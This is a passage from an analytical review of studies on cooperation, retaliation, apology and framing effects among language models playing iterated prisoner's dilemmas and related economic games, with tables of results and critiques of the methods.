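A model may also keep retaliating because it has misjudged its opponent. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studied this in a fairly small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which writes out its reasoning before choosing. The model played 50 games against each of five scripts: always-cooperate, always-defect, random, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. It saw the previous ten rounds and was told that the game had a 70% chance of continuing after each round, though every game actually lasted 30 rounds.

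Tirapongprasert and colleagues cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions, one about what kind of opponent it faced and one about what it would choose. They used the probabilities the model assigned to the answers to track how its view of the opponent and its intended move changed during the reasoning.

Reasoning helped against four of the five scripted opponents. Against always-cooperate, the average probability of the most profitable move rose from 27% before reasoning to 83% after, because the model learned to defect. In one game it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected in the other 23. GPT-4, by contrast, had never exploited a partner that always cooperated.

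Cooperating is the most profitable move against tit-for-tat, but reasoning lowered the probability of cooperation from 71% to 35%. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with the wrong view of this opponent, the model had correctly identified tit-for-tat at some earlier point. The probability of defecting against tit-for-tat rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten.

The model's own defections caused much of the confusion between tit-for-tat and always-defect. Tit-for-tat copies a defection, the model defects in return, and soon both players have defected in each of the last ten rounds. An always-defect opponent would produce the same history. The only way to tell the two strategies apart is to cooperate once and see whether the opponent follows, but a model that has already classified its opponent as always-defect has no reason to do so.

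With a 70% chance of continuing after each round, the mistake more than halves the model's expected score. If both players are defecting and the model continues to defect, its expected total is 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 points. If it forgives the other player and cooperates from now on, it gets 0 in this round and 3 in each later one, for an expected total of 0.7 × 10 = 7 points.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked inside the model for signs of what drove these decisions, using a method that estimates which words each layer makes the model more likely to produce. In round 17 of one tit-for-tat game, words such as "exploit" appeared in the model's internal activity 605 tokens before it wrote about exploitation. In its written reasoning, the model considered tit-for-tat, then the possibility that the opponent was punishing or exploiting it, and finally chose to defect.

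Across all games, words related to punishment appeared in about 70% of the model's reasoning segments when its opponent played tit-for-tat, compared with 59% when its opponent always cooperated. This is consistent with the model taking retaliation into account, but it isn't evidence of resentment. Words related to exploitation were about as common against opponents that always cooperated (23%) as against random opponents (25%). An opponent that always cooperates never exploits the model, so in those games the words more likely refer to the model's chance to exploit its opponent.

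A profit-seeking model can therefore look unforgiving because it misjudges its opponent's strategy. In the suspicious tit-for-tat test proposed above, a model that kept defecting might be unforgiving or might have mistaken the opponent for one that always defects, so researchers would also need to ask it to predict the opponent's moves.

### Apologies between agents

In the experiments so far, players could communicate only through their moves. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) let them apologise. It tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3, pairing each model only with a copy of itself. The copies did not play the first round. Instead, the prompt told them how it had ended, for example that one had defected and the other had cooperated. Payoffs were penalties, so lower numbers were better. In one version, each player received 2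 for mutual cooperation and 6 for mutual defection, while a lone cooperator received 10 and a lone defector 0.

Each copy decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of at most 30 words and chose a reason, such as remorse or repairing trust, from a list. Both copies saw all of this and then chose whether to cooperate in the next round. In some trials, they also learned how an earlier round had ended and who had apologised. The first experiment produced 8,160 records.

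GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected, and rarely when they had cooperated. Mistral often apologised after cooperating with a partner that had defected, and Claude sometimes did. After one copy had defected against a cooperator and then apologised, the two copies cooperated at these rates in the next round:

| Model | The defector | The wronged partner |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% (41% without an apology) | 76% (46% without an apology) |
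| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

The wronged partners were far more forgiving than Affonso's results would suggest. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated after only 0.4% of defections in his games but 46% of the time in Ufeoshi and colleagues' study. The apology may be part of the reason, but the difference in design probably matters more. Even without an apology, Claude's wronged copies cooperated 46% of the time, about ten times the rate of Opus 4.6 in Affonso's study. Ufeoshi and colleagues told the models that they were playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, described a single past defection and did not say when the game would end, whereas Affonso's models often faced opponents that defected repeatedly.

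Even the comparison for Claude does not show that apologies cause forgiveness, because the copies decided when to apologise, and their decisions depended on the history. After defecting alone, Claude apologised in about 70% of trials when both copies had apologised in the earlier round, and in 23% when only the defector had. A friendlier history could make both the apology and the later cooperation more likely. To measure the apology's effect, researchers would have to add or remove it at random and keep everything else the same.

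Apologies also did not reliably predict what the apologising copy did next. When neither copy knew about an earlier round, both Mistral copies apologised and then defected in all 30 trials in which one had cooperated and the other had defected. After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated in 49% of the trials in which it apologised and 94% of those in which it did not. Stated reasons were no more reliable. When the defecting copy said that it wanted to repair trust, both copies then cooperated in about 74% of Claude's trials but only 23% of Mistral's.

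In a second experiment, an apologising copy could also offer compensation by taking on some of the other's penalty. For example, a defector with a penalty of 0 could take on 5 points of its partner's penalty of 10, leaving both with 5. After one-sided defections, apologies with compensation were followed by mutual cooperation for GPT-5.5 and Gemini but not for Claude or Mistral. The transfer changed the penalties shown to both copies before their next choice, but the totals had no other effect, so offering compensation was only a slightly greater sacrifice for a model than apologising alone.

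## How cooperation changes with rounds left, reasoning and model version

Most recent models cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection, but this pattern doesn't show why they cooperate. A player that only wants more points may cooperate to avoid retaliation, then stop once its partner has no round left in which to retaliate. Another player may keep cooperating in the last round, even though this lowers its score and brings nothing in return. Researchers can tell these players apart by changing how many rounds remain, or how certain the players are that the game will continue.

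### When cooperation pays for itself

Let T be the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. The earlier calculation for a grim-trigger partner then works for any payoffs. If the game continues after each round with probability p, cooperating forever earns an expected R/(1 − p) and defecting earns T + pP/(1 − p). Multiplying both totals by 1 − p shows that cooperation does at least as well when

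R ≥ (1 − p)T + pP

which rearranges to

p ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The top of the fraction is what a player gains from one defection. The bottom adds what the player loses in each later round. For payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 0.5, the same as before. Raising T from 5 to 7 lifts it to 0.67. For the payoffs that Akata and colleagues used (10, 8 and 5), the threshold is 2/5, or 0.4.

Above the threshold, cooperation can be worthwhile, but it is not guaranteed. Two players who always defect also have no reason to change, because cooperating alone only loses points. The formula does not include a lone cooperator's payoff, but that payoff matters at the start of a game, when a player has to risk it to find out what kind of partner they have.

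In a game of known length, another round is certain to follow every round but the last. If a selfish player knows that the partner will play tit-for-tat for ten rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the best plan is to cooperate nine times and defect in round ten, which earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points. Cooperating throughout earns 30, and defecting throughout earns 14. Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a rational player can have reason to build a cooperative reputation even in a game with a known end. A player who cooperates until the last round and then defects is therefore probably cooperating as a means to earn more points. One who cooperates with a cooperative partner in round ten gives up 2 points.

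### The last of ten rounds

Affonso has the broadest data on the last round. He tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, ranging from auctions to bargaining. The models behaved much alike in games of coordination and strategic depth, but their cooperation rates ran from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates come from ten cooperation games in which the model was told how many rounds it would play.

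| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

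Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 cooperate while it benefits them. Gemini 3 Pro played 61 of these games and defected in the last round of every one. Words such as "trust" and "reputation" were common in its written answers through round nine, but "strategic" and "defect" replaced them in round ten. GPT-4.1 showed nearly the same pattern.

Three of the four larger Claude models hardly changed their play at the end. Affonso suggests that they value cooperation for its own sake, as a "terminal value". The summary of his paper gives a last-round cooperation rate of 57% for Anthropic's frontier models in general, but the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was only 32%.

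Opus 4.6's 57% cooperation rate in the last round comes from 72 games, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 68%. If 59% of its opponents cooperated in round nine, its rates for the whole game (92.8% after cooperation and 4.5% after defection) would produce 57% cooperation in round ten. Opus 4.6 may therefore have kept playing near tit-for-tat without adjusting for the end of the game. It probably cooperated in the last round far more than 57% of the time with cooperative partners and almost never with hostile ones.

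This fits a model that values mutual cooperation, but it also fits a model that copies the previous move and ignores how many rounds are left. Affonso concedes that the larger Claude models may not be inclined to apply backward induction. Raising the reward for defecting in round ten alone would help distinguish the two explanations. A model that places a limited value on cooperation should defect if the reward is high enough, while a model that only copies moves should not change its behavior.

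The comparison with people, who cooperate in 10 to 20% of last rounds, is also uneven. Those people played against other people, who were likely to defect at the end, while Opus 4.6 played only against scripts, some of which cooperate to the end whatever happens. In some of the ten games, restraint can also be the selfish choice. In one, players harvest from a shared stock that collapses if they take too much, so holding back in the last round protects a player's own harvest.

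### Known and uncertain endings

If models cooperate as a means to gain in later rounds, they should cooperate more when the game may continue than when they know it is about to end. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) tested this in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* by rerunning an experiment that Pedro Dal Bó published in 2005. His subjects played some prisoner's dilemmas of one, two or four rounds, and others in which a random draw after each round decided whether the game continued. He matched the two kinds by expected length. A game that continues with probability 0.5 lasts two rounds on average, and one that continues with probability 0.75 lasts four.

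Zheng and colleagues gave six models the same payoffs and nearly the same instructions, which described the player as a UCLA undergraduate who would earn real dollars. Each session included four copies of each model, which played against copies of the other models. The payoffs were 100 for a lone defector, 65 each for mutual cooperation, 35 each for mutual defection and 10 for a lone cooperator. The threshold continuation probability is therefore 35/65, or about 0.54, so 0.5 is just below it and 0.75 is above it.

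| Player | 1 round | Continues with probability 0 | 2 rounds | Continues with probability 0.5 | 4 rounds | Continues with probability 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 9% | 10% | 27% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 100% | 25% | 100% | 31% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 63% | 38% | 65% | 41% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 31% | 38% | 48% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13% | 3% | 25% | 23% | 21% | 14% |
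| o1 | 0% | 3% | 3% | 9% | 3% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

People cooperated more when the ending was uncertain, and even more when another round was more likely, as theory predicts. They did not follow the threshold exactly, since 27% of their choices were cooperative when the chance of another round was 0.5.

On average, the models cooperated about as often as people did. The rate was 24% for models and 21% for people in the four-round game, and 38% for both at a continuation probability of 0.75. No individual model cooperated at these rates, however. DeepSeek-R1 and o1 almost never cooperated, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always did when a random draw ended the game.

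The first two columns describe the same game, because a game that continues with probability 0 has one round. People treated the two versions alike. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in 12 of 32 choices when the prompt said there was one round, but in all 32 when it said the game would continue with probability 0. Zheng and colleagues think that wording about a possible future prompts cooperation whatever the odds. That fits the two Claude models, whose cooperation rates barely changed as the probability rose from 0 to 0.75. The other four models averaged about 9% in both versions of the one-round game, much like people. As the probability rose from 0.5 to 0.75, crossing the threshold, people cooperated more but all four of these models cooperated less.

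### Whether reasoning lowers cooperation

o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models. Working through the payoffs should lead a selfish player to defect in a single prisoner's dilemma, but in a long game it should also reveal the cost of retaliation.

Two studies from 2025 are usually cited for the claim that reasoning makes models selfish. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, by Li and Shirado, takes its title from a 2012 paper by Rand, Greene and Nowak that links giving to intuition in people. *Corrupted by Reasoning*, by Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, uses the public goods game, in which several players decide how much to pay into a common fund. In one common version, four players have 10 tokens each, and the fund pays every player half a token for each token contributed. Contributing a token therefore loses the contributor half a token but gains the group one.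 A selfish player contributes nothing and still collects a share of the fund, which economists call free-riding. In a meta-analysis of human players that Affonso cites, people contributed 37.7% of their tokens on average.

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two studies as showing that reasoning models can cooperate less than other models and tend towards choices that benefit the individual but harm the group.

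The results for o1 and DeepSeek-R1 in Zheng and colleagues' experiment fit this account. Defection is the correct choice for a selfish player in the one-round games, but it is more debatable when the continuation probability is 0.75. Against a grim-trigger partner, a player who always cooperates expects 260 points and one who always defects expects 205. Against a partner who always defects, a player who cooperates once and then defects expects 115 points, and one who defects from the start expects 140. Cooperating at first is therefore the better choice if at least 31% of partners play grim trigger and the rest always defect.

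The actual partners were different. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in 99% of its choices at this probability, so it must have punished defection rarely, if at all. A player who always defects against an unconditional cooperator has an expected score of 400 points. So, whether or not o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had worked this out, they may have scored well by defecting against partners like these.

The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet complicate the claim that reasoning makes models cooperate less. It ran with extended thinking, which lets it reason before answering, and still cooperated in about two thirds of its choices when the ending was uncertain. It cooperated less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in those games, but more in games known to last two or four rounds. Comparing the two models also mixes the effect of reasoning with everything else that changed between them.

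Switching reasoning on and off in the same model gives a cleaner comparison. Affonso did this with two small models and found almost no difference in cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without thinking and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 28.5% of the time without and 26.5% with. Thinking did improve both models' scores in games of strategic depth. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated somewhat more than DeepSeek-V3 (36.6% against 31.0%), the reverse of what Zheng and colleagues found. R1 cooperated at most 2% of the time in their study, which shows how much the setting matters. Affonso's figure covers ten different games, most of them against other models and scripts, and his prompts did not describe a student earning dollars.

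Some reasoning models may defect because they look only at the current round. *SODE* (Jung, Oh et al., 2026) compared small open models that write out long reasoning, such as Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Think, with ordinary chat models of similar size, such as Llama-3.1-8B. To test reciprocity, it had each model play 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against generous scripts, which help sustain mutual cooperation, and extortionate scripts, which cooperate just often enough to profit from a partner who keeps cooperating.

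The chat models often failed to retaliate and let extortioners exploit them. The reasoning models gave too much weight to the immediate payoff and undermined cooperation that would have earned them more in the long run. A short reminder to maximise the total over all rounds increased conditional cooperation in several of the reasoning models. Since the reminder was about points, not kindness, these models seem to have cooperated more because they took better account of future rounds. o1-mini made a similar mistake as an investor when it treated a ten-round trust game as a single round.

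The evidence for a general effect of reasoning is therefore weak. Reasoning models defect more in several one-round or short games, where defecting is the best choice for a selfish player. In longer games, whether reasoning raises or lowers cooperation depends on the model and on whether its reasoning takes later rounds into account.

### When more memory means less cooperation

Liu and colleagues found that reasoning reduced cooperation most when models could see a long record of past play. They tested seven open models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-OSS-120B, in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, the trust game and the traveler's dilemma (where players claim sums of money and the lower claim earns a bonus). Copies of one model played together for up to 500 rounds. The models were told to aim for a high long-term total and that there was a high chance, typically 99%, of another round.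 A 99% chance easily meets the threshold for cooperation.

Liu and colleagues varied only how many past rounds the models could see, from none to the last 80. Cooperation declined as the history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, an effect they call the memory curse. In the public goods game, GPT-OSS-120B contributed in 75% of cases when it saw two past rounds and in 4% when it saw 80. In the trust game, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rate fell from 51% to under 10%.

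The "memory curse" was mostly absent from the prisoner's dilemma, the game researchers most often use to test forgiveness. Five of the seven models cooperated in nearly every round at every history length from one to 80. Mistral-7B's cooperation rate fell from 97% to 85%, and only GPT-OSS-20B's fell sharply, from 92% with two rounds of history to 21% with 80. The effect was much stronger in the other three games.

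A long history probably reduces cooperation because one defection triggers another in reply, and both stay in the prompt for dozens of rounds. With a history of two rounds, they disappear after two rounds of cooperation, so a short memory works like forgiveness. Liu and colleagues note that very long memories also reduced cooperation among people in a 2021 experiment by Ma and colleagues.

To test whether the length of the prompt or its content caused the decline in cooperation, they kept 80 rounds of history in the trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. All five models tested recovered much of their cooperation, so length alone doesn't cause the decline. However, any conditional cooperator would cooperate more after reading that its partner had nearly always cooperated. The recovery shows that the models respond to the record, as reciprocity requires,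 but it doesn't show whether they weigh old defections too heavily.

Pairing a copy of a model shown two past rounds with a copy shown 80 is more informative, because both played the same game. In the trust game, the Llama-4-Scout copy with the short history cooperated 28 percentage points more often than its partner. In three-player public goods games, a GPT-OSS-20B copy with a short history cooperated 33 points more often than the two long-history copies it played with.

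Cooperation usually held up better when Liu and colleagues had the models answer without writing out their reasoning. With 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time without reasoning and 6.9% of the time with it. That comparison comes from the game in which reasoning reduced this model's cooperation most, evidently the trust game, since Llama-3.3-70B cooperated fully with reasoning in the other three. Liu and colleagues picked each model's game this way, so the largest drops, of 65 to 93 percentage points, are extreme cases. They attribute the effect to the written reasoning, which often lists past defections and so makes retaliation easier to justify.

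They also trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. When given 80 rounds of history, the trained model cooperated almost 100% of the time in that game, up from 50%, and 100% of the time in the trust game, up from 35%, even though the training examples did not cover the trust game. The researchers selected the examples by their style of reasoning, regardless of the final choice, but 98% ended in cooperation. The training may therefore have taught the model to plan ahead or simply to cooperate. Pairing it with a partner that always defects would show which, because a forward-looking player would soon stop cooperating.

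### Differences between developers and versions

Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability does. He also reports that cooperation changes sharply, and in opposite directions, between versions from the same developer. The table gives the rates behind both claims, with models listed by release order within each group.

| Developer | Smaller models | Larger models |
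|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 56.8% | Gemini 3 Pro 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7% |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 39.8% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 69.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 70.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 70.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 71.5% |

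The fall from 50.3% to 1.5% at OpenAI covers only its smaller models, and it includes the step from a Mini to the even smaller Nano of the same generation as if it were a change of version. Within each size, cooperation still fell steeply, from 50.3% to 6.3% for the Mini models and from 15.1% to 1.5% for the Nano models. The larger models fell and then recovered, and GPT-5.4 is only about five points below GPT-4.1, well within the margin of error. Google's rise also reversed with its newest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which cooperated about 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro.

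GPT-5 Mini defects less than twice as often as GPT-4o Mini (94% compared with 50%) and cooperates about an eighth as often. Affonso warns that a company replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but 33 is the ratio of GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate to GPT-5 Nano's.

The comparison between small and large models has a more serious flaw. The frontier models played only against scripted opponents, once in each game, while the smaller models also played one another. In rounds after the first, Opus 4.6 was responding to a cooperative move 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

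A reciprocator cooperates more when its opponents do, so part of the gap between Opus and Haiku comes from differences in their opponents' moves. Haiku cooperated after 68.5% of cooperative moves and 5.1% of defections. At these rates, it would have cooperated in about 51% of later rounds, instead of 37%, if it had faced Opus's mix of moves. Opus cooperated in 68% of its later rounds, so the gap would shrink from 31 points to 17. This adjustment may go too far, because a model that cooperates also gets more cooperation from scripts such as tit-for-tat. The difference between the models is probably between 17 and 31 points.

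The reported trial counts don't add up either. The methods describe 54,560 trials for the smaller models and about 3,300 for the frontier models, roughly 57,900 in all, but the stated total is 51,906. A table of trials per model does sum to 51,906, but it lists 1,529 trials for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 4,532 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The design required every small model to meet every other five times in every game, which would make their counts about equal. Some pairings must be missing, so even the small models' rates come from different mixes of opponents. The paper is a preprint by a single author, Affonso, who did not run the planned checks with other cover stories, goals and personalities at scale.

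The claim that the developer matters most has little statistical support. The table Affonso cites for it lists averages and ranges but does not divide the variance among developer, size and generation. OpenAI's models alone span 52 points, more than the 35 points spanned by the seven developers' averages. The best evidence for a developer effect is that Anthropic's four larger models all fall between 69% and 72%, though this does not show whether training produced the effect.

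### Strategies written in advance

Another way to compare versions is to have models write complete strategies instead of choosing a move each round. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and turned the strategies into computer programs. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) did the same with four newer models.

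1. The model writes 25 strategies of each type in ordinary language, and a model from the same developer converts them into code.
2. Every strategy plays every other for 1,000 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.
3. A simulated population starts with four agents of each type. At each step, the program copies one agent, favouring high earners, and removes another.
4. The run ends when all twelve agents are of one type. If earnings made no difference, each type would win a third of the runs.

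The table shows how often the aggressive type won. The models received the request directly, as a story such as a trade negotiation, or directly with an instruction to criticise and improve the first draft.

| Model | Direct request | Story | Direct request, then self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 13% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 14% | 16% |
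| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 5% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 19% | 27% |

Aggressive strategies won less than a third of the runs in every case. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the cooperative bias reported by Willis and colleagues persists in newer models, because the cooperative type won most often in 10 of his 12 combinations of model and request. But the contest between cooperative and neutral strategies is weak evidence for this. With the direct request, neutral strategies from three of the four newer models cooperated with one another in at least 99.9% of rounds, so they earned about as much as the cooperative ones and chance decided which of the two won.

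Aggressive strategies did poorly largely because matches lasted 1,000 rounds, so a defector gained once and then faced retaliation. The aggressive strategies that GPT-5.4 Mini wrote when asked directly earned about 1.1 points a round against its cooperative ones, which earned 3 among themselves. Cooperating was therefore a way to score well in the tournament. The neutral strategies are better evidence of what models do without instructions to be kind or ruthless, and they nearly always cooperated with one another.

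Errors weaken this advantage. When Zúñiga Bolívar had the program reverse each move with 10% probability, aggressive strategies won more often in all 12 combinations, since an accidental defection can set off retaliation. When eight of the twelve starting agents were aggressive, with the same error rate, aggressive agents won 52 to 77% of runs, compared with the 67% expected by chance.

The wording of the request made at least as much difference to the outcome as the developer did, although Zúñiga Bolívar calls the developer the strongest correlate. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the aggressive type won 2% of runs after a direct request and 24% after a story. The largest gap between models after a direct request was 12 percentage points. The two Google models also differed from each other. He acknowledges that the results come from a single set of 75 strategies per model and request, and that a developer's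 skill at writing code could be mistaken for a difference in cooperation.

His most cooperative model, GPT-5.4 Mini, came from OpenAI, whose small models were the least cooperative in Affonso's games. But Affonso did not test that version, and choosing moves in a game with a known last round is a different task from writing a strategy for a long match. Results from other tournaments also conflict. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, Payne and Alloui-Cros also found OpenAI's models cooperative and Google's aggressive. Vallinder and Hughes, who used older models and a game about helping others who may not return the favour, ranked Claude first, Gemini second and GPT last. Willis and colleagues later simulated hundreds of agents that adopt one another's strategies, and found that newer models produced worse results for the group than older ones.

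## Sensitivity to wording, personas and system prompts

In Zúñiga Bolívar's tournaments, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote far more successful aggressive strategies when the request was framed as a story than when it was made directly. Many other studies also find that models play differently when the prompt changes. Whether this counts against a model depends on what changed. A new prompt may change the game itself, through the payoffs, the number of rounds or the player's goal. It may keep the game but change its social meaning, through a cover story or a character for the player. Or it may change only the notation, such as the letter that stands for cooperation or the order of the options.

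A sensible player responds to changes in the game, but responding to how the options are labelled is a fault, because a player has no reason to prefer the letter J to the letter F.

Sensitivity to a game's social framing is harder to judge, because people respond to it too. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, cite an experiment in which people made different choices when researchers presented a game as a Wall Street venture rather than a community endeavour. This need not be irrational, since the description hints at how the other player will behave, and a conditional cooperator acts on that.

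*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) cites an argument by Gui and Toubia that changing a prompt can also change what a model infers about variables the prompt leaves unstated. If the prompt calls the players friends, for example, the model may assume that they will meet again, which makes a one-shot game more like a repeated one. The model may therefore be playing a different game even when the payoffs stay the same.

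### Letters, order and units

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, measured the effect of notation on a task simpler than a game. They showed GPT-4 three sets of items and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. They had drawn the items at random, so an unbiased model would pick each of the two half the time. GPT-4 picked whichever of the two was listed first in 63% of cases, and when the sets were labeled with letters, it picked B over C in 74%. When B was also listed before C and the question asked for the closer set, it picked B in 92%.

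*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites evidence that the order of scenarios shifts people's moral judgements too, but the effect on models can be much larger. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) reversed the order of the answers in simulated psychology experiments, and a third of the GPT results tested did not hold. In one experiment, GPT chose a kiss from a favourite film star over cash in every run, but in only 54% of runs when the cash was listed first.

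Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found similar effects in matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. He wrote twelve versions of each prompt, varying the letters that labelled the actions and the order in which the actions appeared. When the models had to answer immediately, Qwen3.8 27B chose an action 29 percentage points less often if it was labelled J than if it was labelled F. Nemotron 3.5 chose an action 48 percentage points more often if it was labelled Z than if it was labelled W. Affonso, and Akata and colleagues, also used J and F as labels.

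Letting the models reason first removed most of the effect of option order wherever the payoffs clearly favoured one action. When one prize was eight times the base prize, all six models went for the larger prize in at least 95% of replies, as 96% of people had in an earlier experiment. When the payoffs favoured neither action, the models nearly always took the first one listed. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 replies, and three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) each did so in 348 to 355 of 360. Order may therefore matter most in fairness games when a model's own gain and its concern for the other player nearly cancel out.

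Gemini 2.0 Flash shows the clearest fault of this type in the dictator game. Einwiller and colleagues found that it gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin". They also replaced money with litres of water and kilograms of rice, but a change in giving there is less of a fault, because a person might reasonably share these differently from cash.

Gemini also gave a larger share when the sum was larger, whereas people tend to give a smaller share. Einwiller and colleagues plot these shifts without stating averages, so it is hard to compare their size with that of Foster's.

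### Multiplying every payoff

In theory, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number gives neither a selfish player nor an inequity-averse one a reason to choose differently. The threshold continuation probability for cooperation, (T − R)/(T − P), is a ratio, so multiplying T, R and P by 10 leaves it unchanged. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a player's own payoff, the shortfall and the advantage all grow by the same factor, so the ranking of outcomes stays the same.

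Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this on five models. Two copies of a model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, presented as a criminal interrogation. Each player received a penalty of 2 for mutual cooperation and 6 for mutual defection, while a lone cooperator received 10 and a lone defector 0. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and played 200 games for each model and factor. The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rate over the ten factors.

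| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | 24.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | 63.6 |

The difference between the highest and lowest rates is always positive, even for a model that ignores the factor. Han and colleagues therefore shuffled the factors among the games 2,000 times, and the shuffling almost never produced differences this large. By comparison, people's offers hardly changed with the stakes in the ultimatum experiments that Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled.

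Grok mostly defected at the smallest penalties and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones, and GPT-5.4 Nano also became more cooperative as the penalties grew. A person might defend changing their choice with the stakes by saying they would give up only a fixed amount of money to cooperate. Such a player would show the opposite pattern, cooperating when defecting saves a few cents and defecting when it saves thousands of dollars.

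The largest shifts came when the penalties were small fractions. Han and colleagues cannot say whether the models responded to the size of the numbers or to the decimal points. Foster's results are compatible with the decimal-point explanation. He raised his base prize from $10 to $100 and $1,000, all whole numbers, and no tenfold increase moved a model's average choice by more than 4.4 points. But he used a different game and different models.

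### Cover stories and system prompts

Lorè and Heydari had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, under different cover stories. The players were two chief executives, two industry leaders making a joint environmental commitment, two colleagues competing for a promotion, or two friends trying to reach a compromise. According to Phelps and Russell's summary, GPT-3.5 followed the story and was most generous between friends, while GPT-4 mostly followed the logic of the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, GPT-4's cooperation was at its maximum between friends and at its minimum in every other story.

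Lorè and Heydari describe GPT-4 as responding to both the game's structure and its context, which fits this result better than the idea that it ignores context. A model that switches from defecting to cooperating when its partner is a friend may be responding to loyalty between friends, or to the likelihood that friends will play again. Telling the model that the friends will never learn each other's choices would help separate the two explanations.

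*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) added a line with a pre-filled choice to two social dilemmas. The models followed the suggestion more when the line read like an instruction than when it read like a permission. The wording affected the size of the shift more than the choice of model did. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so part of the difference between the two wordings may be obedience, which developers want.

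A change of vocabulary can also have no effect. The standard prompt in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* called the common pot a "climate account", described missing the target as a "disaster" and said that the group "must" reach it. Replacing these with plain words did not change the models' contributions, even when there was no risk of loss and contributing only cost the player money. Adding a sentence saying that only the player's own final cash mattered did lower contributions at zero risk for most of the five models, but that sentence changes the game by stating a goal.

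Most dictator experiments use a short system prompt or none, while AI companies' chat products use long ones. Einwiller and colleagues tested every model with eight system prompts: an empty one, three very short ones, and the published prompts for DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. The short prompts made little difference, except to Mixtral.

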